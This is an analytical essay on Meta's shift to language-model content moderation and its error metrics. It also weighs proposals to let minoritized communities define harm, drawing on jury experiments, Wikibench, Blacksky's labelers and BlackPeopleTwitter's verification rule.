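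These would be real benefits for minoritized users, who also get scammed. But all the test results in the announcement concern scams, impersonation, account theft and sexual solicitation. Detecting a phishing message, for example, does not require recognizing a reclaimed slur, so the results are little evidence of how well the systems would judge a line of poetry that contains one. "Covering" a language also does not mean judging it as well as other languages. Meta did not say whether the improvement for sexual solicitation extended to transgender users' posts, which would have made that figure more useful to them.

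### Meta's shift to language models

Meta said in March that it would introduce the new systems over the next few years, each only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods. Bloomberg reported the same day that the company would soon cut back on the outside firms that supply many of its moderators. Meta also said that people would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and on reports to the police.

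The change seems to have gone faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review that year. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) repeats that figure and adds that user appeals usually still went to people. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta aimed to cut human review by more than 90 per cent by the end of the year, but only for certain types of content. Some accounts, including APC's, described this as a plan to replace 90 per cent of all moderation, which goes beyond the reported target.

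Meta is increasingly using AI instead of human reviewers for moderation. Sources told a newspaper that the main aim was to help pay for the company's investment in AI, but Meta denies this and cites quality, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13 per cent fewer errors on average and found 10 per cent more violations. Both motives could be genuine. Results could still be worse for a small group, because its posts barely affect the average.

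Meta first used Google's Gemini and then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions, according to RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026). Those decisions presumably include mistakes like the one on the Argentine poem. If Meta did not correct them before training, the model will have learned to repeat them. Slang also keeps changing, and a company with fewer moderators has fewer new decisions to train a model on those changes.

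### What Meta's error rates cover

In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of the content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Its precision, the share of removals that were correct, was "more than 90%" on Facebook and "more than 87%" on Instagram, according to figures quoted by Social Media Today. Up to about one Instagram removal in eight could therefore have been a mistake. Both rates can be true because most content is never removed. Even a 0.1 per cent error rate would mean 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. One fault in an automated system can also affect everyone at once. Meta's report mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a brief period.

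Precision is useful, but few outsiders could measure it because they never see what a platform has removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates it from samples. But one global figure can hide a very bad result for a small group. Suppose Instagram makes 10,000 removals, of which 200 are posts by queer users, and half of those 200 are mistakes. If 11 per cent of the other 9,800 removals are also mistakes, there are 1,178 mistakes in total, and overall precision is 88.2 per cent, which would still meet Instagram's published figure.

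Precision also doesn't account for abuse that stays up. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes, and that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20 per cent. Precision can therefore improve while users suffer more harassment.

Removals are also judged against Meta's own policy, so a removal counts as correct if the content broke the rules, whatever the people concerned think of them. While "tugeges" was on Meta's slur list, removing the Kenyan comment could have counted as a success. Outsiders need the company's cooperation to check any of this, and platforms have often refused to give details of their automated systems or made misleading statements about them, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

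A platform could answer many of these questions by letting independent researchers sample the posts it removed and the posts it left up, and having members of the affected groups judge both. Publishing precision by language would be a simpler start. Publishing it by sexual orientation or race would be riskier, because Meta would first have to find out or guess which users are gay or Black.

### Calls for oversight

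In July 2026, EFF accepted that companies will keep using AI to moderate and addressed how they should do it. Its eight recommendations ask companies to use automation to help human moderators rather than replace them, to disclose when they use it, and to audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones, in languages with little data and for marginalized communities. EFF says users should be able to add context to their appeals, and a person should decide them promptly. It also asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, directly or in effect.

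Adding context could have helped the Argentine poet. Requiring human decisions is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since a person rejected the poet's appeal and Lee's users were also human. EFF says the design and oversight of moderation must respond to the communities most affected, but it does not give them the final decision.

The Oversight Board opened its own inquiry on 1 October. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board expects language models to reduce wrongful removals, explain decisions better and reach content that older classifiers and human reviewers cannot. It also warns that they carry biases, make things up, and struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Unlike the outside auditors in the studies above, the Board has had early access to Meta's new system. Because that access is confidential, readers may have to take some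 of the Board's conclusions on trust.

The Board asked for public comments on six subjects: how language models compare with existing systems, when they should pass a case to a person, how to prevent bias while using context, how they perform in languages with little data and on images or sound, what to tell users, and how to test and audit the systems. It did not ask who should decide what counts as harm.

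## Arguments and experiments on letting communities decide

One option is delegation, which gives a community or its representatives the right to decide what counts as harm instead of just asking for their views. Supporters argue that communities have relevant knowledge, that those who suffer the harm should decide, and that people are more willing to accept rules they helped to make. Labelling experiments can test the claim about knowledge and surveys can test the claim about acceptance, but the claim about harm is mainly a moral one.

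### What communities know

The argument from knowledge has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a post does harm often depends on who wrote it, for whom, and how people there use its words.
2. Members of the community concerned know these things more often than a platform's staff do.
3. The people most likely to judge a post correctly should decide what happens to it.
4. Therefore, communities should decide about posts that concern them.

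The Argentine poem and the Kenyan word "tugeges" support the first two premises. So does ModelCitizens, in which outsiders and group members disagreed on more than a quarter of the posts.

The third premise is weaker, because knowledge is a reason to ask people for advice but not always a reason to obey them. A court hears a handwriting expert without letting the expert give the verdict, and Meta could listen to trans women in Buenos Aires in the same way. Supporters of delegation can reply that a platform is free to ignore advice. Meta kept "tugeges" on its slur list until the Oversight Board asked about it. Delegation would remove that risk, but a fast appeal to an independent body would also reduce it. The argument therefore supports some outside check on platforms more strongly than full community control.

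It is also unclear who speaks for a community. The annotators who judged reclaimed slurs for Chance and colleagues often disagreed with other members of their own group. If Meta handed its Argentine slur list to one LGBTQIA+ federation, it might mistake the federation's opinion for that of every gay and trans person in the country. Elections and published dissents would help members challenge their representatives but would not produce agreement. But a platform's users don't agree with one another either, and nobody elected its policy staff. Disagreement within a community is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to speak for all of it, but not a reason to let the platform decide instead.

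### Who bears the harm

The second argument would hold even if a platform's staff knew as much as the community:

1. Hate speech harms some people far more than others.
2. Whoever defines harm decides which injuries count and which ones people must put up with.
3. People who suffer an injury have a stronger claim to define it than people who do not.
4. Therefore, the communities that hate speech targets should define it.

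Two critiques of the assumptions behind the word "toxic" draw on the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who argued that dirt is a by-product of order because people who arrange things into a system have to reject whatever does not fit. *No insides on the outsides* (Discard Studies, 2019) applies this idea to content moderation. *Detecting "Dirt" and "Toxicity"* (Nanna Thylstrup and Zeerak Talat, 2020) likewise treats moderation as what Douglas called pollution behaviour, in which people condemn things that upset their accepted categories.

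On this view, a line of poetry is "toxic" only by somebody's standard of acceptable speech, whereas lead in drinking water is poisonous whatever people think of it. A toxicity score of 0.80 doesn't show whose standard was applied. In *Health and toxicity in content moderation*, Gibson, Docherty and Gillespie found that speakers often use the toxicity metaphor to avoid the hardest problems of democratic governance. The metaphor makes removing speech sound like hygiene rather than taking sides in a dispute about acceptable speech, which would require a justification.

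The criticism applies better to insults than to threats, since a credible threat endangers a trans woman whatever the forum's standards. Defining terms more carefully does not solve the problem. Researchers who worked with OpenWeb, a company that hosts online discussions, define toxicity as a violation of conversational norms, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *What content is "toxic" enough to justify removal?* But a moderator using this definition still has to know whose norms apply.

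A community that could define the problem of hate speech might not choose automated detection as the solution. Parker and Ruths (2023), in *Is hate speech detection the solution the world wants?*, searched computing databases and found that almost 90 per cent of papers on hate speech or offensive language dealt only with automated detection. They then analysed 35 English-language texts by governments, nonprofits and platforms. For each text, they noted who caused the harm, who suffered it, and who was supposed to find it, respond to it and make the rules.

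Only the platforms showed much interest in finding hate speech, and they relied heavily on reports from users. The nonprofits wrote mostly about harm to individuals and usually blamed governments or platforms, often for surveillance or censorship. Governments and platforms each wanted to make the rules themselves.

This shows that computer scientists and other organizations have different priorities, but not that targeted groups reject detection. Parker and Ruths studied published texts and did not interview people who had suffered abuse. A charity might leave out detection because it assumes that platforms can already do it. A charity that wants threats removed within minutes also needs someone or something to find them. Work in Finland gives the criticism some support. Laaksonen and colleagues tried to build a detector for municipal elections there. Wong notes that they came to see turning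 hate speech into data as a distraction from the problem.

Schoenebeck, Haimson and Nakamura (2020), in *Drawing from Justice Theories to Support Targets of Online Harassment*, surveyed 573 people in the United States. They argue that platforms copy criminal justice by punishing offenders, and that they leave the target out of the process. Yet their respondents favoured banning offenders and removing content. People who want targets to have a bigger role may therefore still want the usual penalties.

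#### When the injured party makes the rules

One objection to the argument from harm is that nobody should be the judge in their own case. A wrongful removal also harms the person who wrote the post, who may not belong to the community that made the rule. Supporters can answer that defining harm and applying the definition are separate tasks. A federation could write the rule on anti-trans abuse, and outsiders could hear appeals from users who say they did not break the rule.

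Communities can also harm their own members. Suppose most of a federation's members are gay men who find the word "trava" offensive and vote to ban it. Trans women who use the word for themselves would then have their posts removed under a rule made in their name. The federation could let trans members veto rules about words for trans people. Letting them appeal to an outside body would also protect them, but it would make the community less independent.

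Conflicts between communities are harder to settle. For example, a preacher from a small religious minority might write that gay relationships are sinful. Gay users might call the post hateful, while the preacher's congregation might see its removal as discrimination. Both groups can appeal to the argument from harm, so that argument cannot settle which of them should decide.

Members of either group would also be unlikely to judge the case neutrally. Kwan, Yang and Zhang studied an online marketplace that lets users vote on disputes between buyers and sellers. Sellers on these juries were about 10 per cent more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. The bias was greater in close cases and when jurors felt their group's interests were threatened. It fell by 95 per cent as a juror's experience rose from zero to the typical level in the sample, so practice may help. But disputes over purchases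 rarely involve anyone's faith or sexuality, so experience might reduce bias less in the preacher's case.

Each community could make the rules for its own spaces, and a mixed body could make the rules for shared spaces. A working paper from Harvard's Belfer Center proposes "platform assemblies", modelled on citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question and recommend a policy. Such assemblies usually choose their members by lot, which can leave out small groups unless seats are reserved for them. If a group makes up 1 per cent of users, a randomly drawn assembly of 100 people has about a 37 per cent chance of including no one from that group (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

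Delegation also gives more work to people whom abuse has already hurt. Members of a community may have to read hundreds of threats so that other people see fewer. This is a serious objection to making volunteers judge every post, but a weaker one to letting them write the rules. A federation might need to read only a few hundred examples to write a policy, which paid moderators or software could then apply. The platform could pay for both writing the policy and applying it. Some members would still have to read abuse, and they should be able to stop without ending the community's role.

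### Rules that people help to make

The argument from acceptance concerns everyone who has to live with a decision, including people who dislike it:

1. Moderation works better when people accept decisions they disagree with.
2. People more readily accept rules that they helped to make.
3. Therefore, platforms should let communities help to make the rules.

Researchers call this acceptance *perceived legitimacy*. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the US Supreme Court settling the disputed presidential election of 2000. People complied quickly, and the court's standing did not measurably suffer. This supports the first premise but not the second, because the public had no part in the decision.

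Acceptance is also a questionable goal, because a platform might invite a community to help make the rules so that users complain less about bad ones. If a federation's rule left a threat online and someone got hurt, the platform could even avoid all responsibility by blaming the federation, although the platform had designed and earned money from the feed that spread the threat.

Supporters of delegation can reply that a platform can hand over a decision while keeping its duties. A contract could let the federation define anti-trans abuse while the platform paid for the work, removed emergency threats, published error rates and remained legally responsible for its service. The objection is strong if the contract lacks such terms.

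### Digital juries

Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang (2020), in *Digital Juries*, tested whether people would find moderation fairer if users made the decisions. Their model of a jury has five stages: choosing jurors, preparing them, presenting the case, reaching a decision and carrying it out. They recruited 82 people, who judged cases in groups of six, and compared three procedures:

- *Platform decision:* participants saw what the platform had decided and why, but had no say.
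- *Blind vote:* each juror separately rated how toxic the content was and recommended an action.
- *Deliberation:* jurors discussed the case in a chatroom for at least four minutes before voting, and could keep talking and change their votes.

Unlike the simulated jurors in jury learning, these participants read the content themselves. They rated juries higher than the platform's procedure for legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, but not for efficacy. Juries that deliberated scored higher for care than juries that voted blind. Of the three procedures, 55 per cent of participants liked the platform's least. Those who preferred it mentioned the time juries take, or trusted the expertise of paid moderators and algorithms.

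Participants disagreed about whether a jury's verdict should be binding. This matters for delegation because a jury that only makes recommendations is a form of consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The people who rated the juries had just served on them, and someone whose post a jury removed might have rated them lower.

A fair procedure should also treat similar cases alike. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, had the same groups judge parallel cases, changing the participants' pseudonyms between cases so that they would not realize they had already worked together. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the groups were consistent about 63 per cent of the time, compared with about 46 per cent when the researchers combined the votes of people who had not talked to each other.

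Deliberation therefore helped, but even a deliberating jury gave inconsistent verdicts more than a third of the time. Hu and colleagues also found that the consistency came partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority's view, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. If two of six jurors know "trava" as a word trans women use for themselves and the other four know it only as an insult, discussion may just make the four more certain. As with annotators drawn at random, most juries would include no members of a small group.

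### What the public thinks of juries

Most users never serve on a jury, so whether they accept its decisions depends on how it looks from outside. Pan and colleagues showed 93 US Facebook users real posts that might count as hate speech, incitement to violence or misinformation, drawn from a set of nine chosen mainly because people disagreed about them. Each participant saw four decisions, attributed to a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of Facebook users, though the researchers had chosen at random whether each post stayed up. Participants then rated the process on five questions about trust, fairness, authority and similar matters.

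The expert panel scored 1.7 points higher than the jury and 1.8 points higher than the algorithm, on a scale with a range of 20 points, although the researchers had expected the jury to do best. The other differences were too small to be statistically reliable. In written comments, 30 per cent of participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions, and 26 per cent thought the selection of jurors was not strict enough. When asked which process was most impartial, 51 per cent chose the algorithm and 18 per cent chose the jury. However, 42 per cent said in some form that groups could be more trustworthy or impartial than individuals, which favours juries over lone contractors.

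Whether participants agreed with a decision mattered far more than who had made it. Those who agreed most and those who agreed least differed by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the largest difference between processes. Changing who decides may therefore do little to satisfy people who think the decision is wrong.

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate imaginary panels that would decide whether online content was harmfully misleading. Participants had to suppose that the panel had reached a decision they disagreed with, because legitimacy matters most in such cases.

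| Who decides | Average rating, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject | 4.17 |
| Three laypeople from a politically balanced panel | 3.61 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.45 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.15 |
| A computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| A coin flip | 2.78 |
| Thirty laypeople from a representative pool who passed a knowledge test and discuss the case | 4.21 |

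All the three-person panels in the table decided without discussion, and their lay members took no test. These lay juries were rated much lower than the expert panels. Larger juries, a test and discussion each raised the ratings, and together they closed the gap. Increasing a jury from 30 to 3,000 people did not raise the ratings further. Republicans rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the opposite.

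These results count against the idea that the public will accept a decision simply because ordinary users made it. They are weaker evidence about delegating decisions to minoritized communities, because the juries came from the general public or from all the users of a platform, never from the group that a post concerned. Only 3 per cent of the participants in the Facebook study, about three people, were Black, so it cannot show what Black users would accept. Martel and colleagues asked about misleading content, where a doctor is an obvious expert on a medical claim. The best expert on a reclaimed slur may be a trans woman who uses it, and neither experiment tested whether the public would see her as an expert or as someone with an interest in the result.

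### Wikipedia editors who wrote their own test

A community can also exercise power by deciding how to judge AI models. In *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024), 12 volunteer editors of the English Wikipedia spent a week building a dataset to test the models that look for damaging edits. They could label edits during their normal work, using a tool the researchers had added to the site.

For each edit, every editor could record a personal label and a level of confidence. The edit also had a shared "primary" label, which started as the first person's label but could be changed by anyone. Wikipedia's editors traditionally settle disputes by discussion instead of voting, so the software did not simply use the majority's label. The personal labels stayed in the data, so later users could see who had disagreed.

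The editors soon found that they needed better definitions. They disagreed about whether adding links to a paragraph already full of them damaged the article, and the researchers had defined a damaging edit only as one that causes damage. After a discussion, the editors defined a constructive edit as one that improves the article, and decided that an edit that makes no difference counts as "not damaging". They also decided to leave out edits that only administrators could see, and added a statement limiting how others should use the data on Wikipedia.

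The finished dataset contained 757 edits. To check its quality, Kuo and colleagues compared its labels with those that individual volunteers had given under an earlier system. The old and new labels differed on 33 edits. Five other editors discussed these edits without seeing either set of labels, and their answers usually matched the new ones. The test was small, but it suggests that the labels did not just reflect the opinions of the 12 people who made them.

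The dataset also changed the ranking of two AI models. The older one, ORES, was trained on labels that volunteers gave to edits, and the newer one, Revert-Risk, on records of which edits other people later undid. Revert-Risk's developers reported that it outperformed ORES in almost all scenarios at predicting which edits people would undo. On the editors' dataset, however, ORES scored 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. This score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen damaging edit as riskier than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

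One edit shows why the rankings differed. An editor had repaired vandalism, and the vandal kept undoing the repair. Revert-Risk correctly flagged the repair as likely to be undone, but that did not make the repair damaging. A model trained on a platform's past removals can have the same weakness.

Wikipedia is unusually well suited to such a project because its editors already had shared rules for settling disputes and were judging articles, not abuse aimed at themselves. The researchers paid each participant up to $150, though some declined the money. Everyone's labels were visible, and one editor worried that less prominent people might follow well-known ones. The editors cannot enforce their statement about the dataset's use because the dataset is public. The paper reports no change in which model Wikipedia uses.

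### A community's policy applied by a model

A jury cannot judge millions of posts, and a dataset does not remove any. With a model that follows written policies, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a community can write the rules and let software apply them at speed. The invented federation in Argentina could proceed as follows:

1. Its representatives write a policy that bans threats and hostile slurs but allows "puto" and "trava" when people use them for themselves or in solidarity.
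2. Other members label several hundred posts, discuss their disagreements, and set half of the posts aside for a final test.
3. The representatives run the model on the remaining half and rewrite any sentence in the policy that it misreads.
4. They run the final test and decide whether the model makes few enough mistakes.
5. If it does, the platform starts using it, and the federation revises the policy as words change.

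Writing the policy is only one of the decisions involved. If the platform merely accepts the federation's text, it keeps most of the others.

| Decision | Who holds it if the platform only accepts the text | What the federation would need |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule says | Federation | A promise that the platform will not edit it |
| What the model sees | Platform | A right to require whole posts, with all their images |
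| Which model to use | Platform | A right to test and reject models |
| What counts as a correct answer | Whoever supplies the test labels | Its own test set |
| How many errors to accept | Platform | A limit written into the contract |
| What happens to a flagged post | Platform | A choice between removal, a warning and human review |
| Who hears appeals | Platform | Reviewers whom the platform cannot overrule |
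| When to stop | Platform | A right to suspend the system |

A community that runs its own service, as Blacksky does for Black users of Bluesky, can hold more of these rights than one that negotiates with Meta. But a community that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers still does not control how the model learned to interpret words. Peter and Devlin note that the usual training for chatbots narrows their answers towards the preferences of the people who guided the training. For example, when the federation writes "in solidarity", the model applies an idea of solidarity that it learned from others.

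#### How accurate the models are

Evidence on accuracy gives little reason to rely on the written policy alone. Well-trained classifiers can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, and in Chance and Chang's audit, adding definitions or an exemption did not reliably help models recognize reclaimed slurs. But no community had written and revised that wording, so the audit does not show how well a current model would follow a policy that a community had improved through repeated tests.

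The federation could test the model itself, but it would need enough examples. If it tested 200 harmless posts containing reclaimed slurs and the model wrongly flagged 12, or 6 per cent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10 per cent. On a platform with 50,000 such posts a month, that would mean between about 1,500 and 5,000 wrongful flags a month. The federation would also need to test abusive posts, because a model that flags nothing would make no errors on the harmless ones.

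Wikibench suggests how community members could build datasets without hiding their disagreements. If half the members consider a post abusive, the federation could have a person review similar posts instead of training the model to treat one side as right.

#### Who hears an appeal

An appeal could go to another AI system. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments on legal decisions and found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. The difference shrank when the person affected had a hearing before the AI judge and when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. The difference seemed to depend more on doubts about the AI's accuracy and thoroughness than on whether people could express their views.

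A user might accept the result of an appeal decided by an AI if it offers a hearing and clear reasons, even if the result is wrong. If the same model applies the same policy to the same text, it will probably repeat its mistake, so an appeal needs new information or a different judge.

Users may also appeal for different reasons. The Argentine poet might say that the model misread the exemption for solidarity. Members of the federation could settle that, since they know what they meant by the exemption. A trans woman might object that the federation has no right to ban a word she uses for herself. If its representatives heard her appeal, they would be judging their own rule, so the appeal should go to reviewers whom neither they nor the platform can dismiss. The reviewers could order her post restored and require the federation to reconsider the rule, but the federation would write any new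 wording.

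## Communities that moderate themselves

Some communities already make decisions that most platforms keep for themselves. Blacksky, a service for Black users of the social network Bluesky, writes its own definitions of harm and has its own moderators. On Reddit, a site made up of separate discussion forums, the volunteers who run BlackPeopleTwitter decide who may comment in some discussions. What such communities can do depends partly on the software and the company that runs it.

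### How Bluesky separates labelling from removal

On Facebook, one company stores the posts, judges them and decides what people see. Bluesky splits these jobs among separate services that anyone can run. Suppose a stranger posts a racist insult aimed at a Black user:

1. A *personal data server*, which stores the stranger's posts, saves the insult.
2. A *relay* collects new posts from all such servers into one stream.
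3. A *labeler* finds the insult in the stream, or learns of it from a user's report, and attaches a label such as "anti-Black harassment".
4. An *application server* matches the post with its labels and passes both to people's apps.
5. If a reader subscribes to that labeler, the app hides the post, covers it with a warning or shows it as normal, depending on the reader's settings.

Readers who do not subscribe to a labeler see the insult without its label. Only Bluesky's own labeler can issue the label that purges a post or account from Bluesky's systems, according to *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues, 2024). Users cannot unsubscribe from that labeler within the Bluesky app, but they can switch to another app on the same network. Subscriptions to other labelers are private, so a harasser cannot look up who uses one.

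Communities can also run a *custom feed*, a selection of posts that other people can choose to read.

| Service | What its operator can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labeler | Attach labels that warn subscribers or hide posts from them | Cannot delete anything or affect non-subscribers |
| Custom feed | Leave posts out, or stop certain accounts from loading the feed | Has no effect outside the feed |
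| App | Build in one or more labelers for all its users | Has no effect on people who use other apps |
| Data server, relay or application server | Refuse to carry a post or an account | Other operators may still carry it |

Labels work better against insults than against some other kinds of abuse. If someone posts a woman's home address, a label hides the post from subscribers, but the people most likely to turn up at her door probably don't subscribe. She needs the company that hosts the post to remove it.

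### Blacksky's feed and labels

Rudy Fraser, a programmer and community organizer from New York, launched Blacksky in May 2023 as a custom feed of posts by Black users. It had 1,807 members about four months later, according to Fraser's *Blacksky*. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that the community had grown to hundreds of thousands by late 2024, and *Blacksky Isn't Just Another Bluesky. Here's the Difference* (Rando, 2026) puts it at more than 3 million by August 2026. These figures may not measure the same thing, because Fraser counted people whose posts went into the feed, while Rando, who writes for Blacksky, does not explain who counts as a community member.

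Harassers soon targeted members. On 4 July 2023, someone added a transphobic joke to the feed, and Fraser found that the same account had been insulting Black trans women who posted there. He removed the post and stopped the account from loading the feed, a penalty that Blacksky calls "Banned From TV". The ban makes it harder to use the feed to find targets, but a banned person can still find the same public posts elsewhere on Bluesky. Since July 2026, members have been able to write posts that only the community can see, which Rando describes as one of their biggest requests.

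Blacksky also runs a labeler. Its moderation guide lists labels for anti-Black harassment, violence, white supremacist or anti-Black rhetoric, and misogynoir (hostility towards Black women that combines racism and sexism). Other labels cover deceptive synthetic media, intimate images shared without consent, and doxxing (publishing someone's private information). In *Building a Culture of (Digital) Safety*, Lauwerends (2026) announced another label in September, for digital blackface. The term originally referred to non-Black people posing as Black online, and later also to their using pictures or videos of Black people to express their own feelings.

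Blacksky's guide treats a slur directed at a Black person or group as harassment, even if the writer masks some of the letters. It makes exceptions for Black users who reclaim a slur among friends, for people who quote an insult to condemn it, and generally for song lyrics. Chance and colleagues found that the author's identity affects how people judge a reclaimed slur. These exceptions are therefore easier for Blacksky's moderators to apply to the main feed, where only Black people are supposed to post, than to strangers' posts from the rest of Bluesky.

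Blacksky automates some moderation decisions. Its feed drops any post that Bluesky's AI-based labeler has labeled, usually as soon as the author publishes it. The main feeds also use Bluesky's labels to filter out sexually explicit images. An error by Bluesky's software can therefore remove a harmless post that Blacksky's moderators would have kept. Fraser complained in 2023 that Bluesky's image labeling marked women in bikinis as suggestive but missed comparable pictures of men. For a separate adult feed, he instead combined two image-recognition models on his own server.

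Blacksky combines people and software in roughly the same way as Bluesky. According to Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report Overview*, software handles problems such as spam networks and child exploitation, and trained moderators review reports of harassment and hate speech. The main difference is that Blacksky's moderators apply definitions that Black users helped to write.

### Who makes Blacksky's rules

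Blacksky's community guidelines (2025) credit 645 members with helping to shape them through the People's Assembly, an online tool for proposing ideas and voting. Lauwerends reports that members vote there on new labels. Members also used the Assembly to deal with a dispute about how Blacksky should use AI. Their views covered the whole range of opinion, so Blacksky added settings that let each person choose whether to use AI features. A majority vote for or against AI would have left many members with a policy they disliked.

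The 645 were a small minority of Blacksky's members, less than 1 per cent even if it had only 100,000 at the time. The guidelines do not break them down by country, gender or age. The group may still have been more representative than a platform's policy staff, but nobody can check this without knowing who was in it.

It is also unclear whether the votes bind the people who run Blacksky. The moderation guide allows labels to change because of "moderation needs" as well as community input, so staff may be able to change them without a vote. Neither Rando nor Lauwerends gives turnout figures or describes a vote that went against the staff's wishes.

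Some of the rules began with expert knowledge. Coghill's research on digital misogynoir helped shape Blacksky's moderation, according to *Reflections from the Trust and Safety Research Conference at Stanford!* (Coghill, 2026). This is compatible with community control as long as members can reject an expert's proposal.

The rules can also restrict members' own opinions. Blacksky prohibits "internalized anti-Blackness", and its guide gives respectability politics as an example of harmful rhetoric. Respectability politics is the idea that Black people should win better treatment by behaving in ways the majority approves of. Some Black people believe this, so a moderator who labels it takes a side in an argument among Black people, which raises the question of who speaks for a community. A label alone does limited damage because subscribers can turn it off, but the guidelines also allow warnings,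 temporary restrictions, suspensions and permanent bans.

### Deciding who belongs

A community that reserves decisions or discussions for its members has to decide who is a member. In 2023, Fraser did not want to be a gatekeeper for Black people, and let anyone, including white people, add a single post to the feed. The 2025 guidelines allow only Black people to post. Blacksky assumes newcomers are joining in good faith, and asks members to report anyone who seems to be an impostor.

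This spares newcomers from proving their race, but it makes a false accusation dangerous. Blacksky immediately and permanently bans anyone who pretends to be Black. It allows no appeal, as with decisions about white supremacy, child sexual abuse material and severe threats. For most other decisions, a second moderator reviews the appeal, and Blacksky aims to answer within seven days. A Black user whom a moderator mistakes for an impostor therefore has less recourse than one who breaks a minor rule, or than the Argentine poet, who could take the case to the Oversight Board.

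BlackPeopleTwitter, a forum that collects funny or insightful social media posts by Black people, asks for proof instead. It had 5.9 million members in August 2024. Its moderators introduced the "Country Club" rule as an April Fool's joke in 2019, then kept it because of the strong response. When a discussion attracts too many comments that break the rules, the moderators can restrict commenting to verified users, though anyone can still read the discussion.

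To be verified, users photograph their forearm next to a piece of paper with their username, the date and the time, and send the picture to the moderators. Black users then get a check mark beside their names. Other people of colour and white "allies" can also be verified, but get no mark.

For *Governance of the Black Experience on Reddit*, Smith, Klassen and colleagues (2024) worked with the moderators to survey the forum's users in December 2021 and received 250 valid responses. About 39 per cent of respondents were Black, 41 per cent white and 20 per cent from other groups.

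| | Black | Other people of colour | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of community, from 3 to 15 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 9.6 |
| Consider themselves members | 57.6% | 26.5% | 11.7% |

Black respondents felt a stronger sense of community, but only by a little over one point. The difference in membership was much larger. Many white respondents described themselves as guests, often without complaint. One wrote that they read to laugh or learn and seldom comment. This may be a success for a forum meant to be a Black space.

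The survey did not ask about the Country Club rule, but 66 people brought it up, with 40 in favour and 26 against. Half of each group was Black, so the disagreement was not simply between Black users and everyone else. Supporters said the rule kept out trolls and unwanted opinions about racism, and that the check marks made comments feel more honest. Some still wanted an easier way to verify people.

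Some Black opponents found the photograph invasive or the process too much trouble. One said the forum felt like "segregation", and another described hostility between African Americans and other Black people. A Black woman said, without mentioning the rule, that the forum was not safe for Black women. The method also has an ugly precedent. Some Black social events used a "brown paper bag test" to charge darker-skinned people for admission and let lighter-skinned people in free. The forum's test favours darker skin, so a light-skinned Black applicant may worry about failing it.

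Smith and colleagues conclude that the rule has helped Black users feel safe, but acknowledge that it alienates some of them. The survey only partly supports this conclusion. It did not compare restricted discussions with open ones or measure abuse before and after the rule. People who had left because of the rule were also unlikely to see a survey posted on the forum. The 66 comments came from people who chose to mention the subject, so the 40 to 26 split may not match opinion among the millions of members.

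### The work and who pays for it

Verification also creates work for moderators. *Normative White Internet Practices* (Frey, 2026) examines 3,219 applications from white people who wanted to become verified allies on BlackPeopleTwitter. The applications date from the year surrounding the murder of George Floyd, a Black man killed by a police officer in Minneapolis in 2020. If each application took three minutes to review, moderators would have done about 160 hours of unpaid work.

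The applications could also be unpleasant to read. Frey, who collaborated with the moderators, found that applicants asked for information, tried to set themselves apart from other white people and managed the impression they made. Frey argues that this behavior put the applicants' own concerns first, even when they presented it as care for others, and that it could harm the moderators who received it. Applicants could do all of this without using a slur, so a hate speech detector would probably have missed it. Frey's qualitative study does not measure how much harm the moderators suffered. Matias (2026), a collaborator of Frey's, adds that reviewing such applications took a lot of time and energy. Matias also thinks automation is important for sparing moderators from very disturbing content.

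AI has given volunteer moderators another task, which Gilbert (2026) describes in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* from experience as a moderator of AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. Since late 2022, the volunteers there have had to judge whether a person wrote an answer, as well as whether it shows expertise. The forum removes AI-generated answers because they can appear much faster than a careful expert's, and Reddit's voting system rewards early answers.

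The moderators sometimes get this wrong and ban real people. Users also accuse each other, and one accused a well-known historian who had posted there for years. Gilbert says the accused are often people with disabilities or people still learning English, especially those from former Commonwealth countries. AskHistorians deletes public accusations and lets people appeal, but some leave anyway.

AskHistorians is not a minoritized community, but its experience is a warning for Blacksky, where members report suspected impostors. In an earlier campaign on Twitter, Black feminists exposed fake Black accounts partly by their incorrect use of African American English. The same test could cast suspicion on a Black user from Brazil or Nigeria who never spoke the dialect. An appeals process like the one at AskHistorians would give such a user a chance to correct the mistake.

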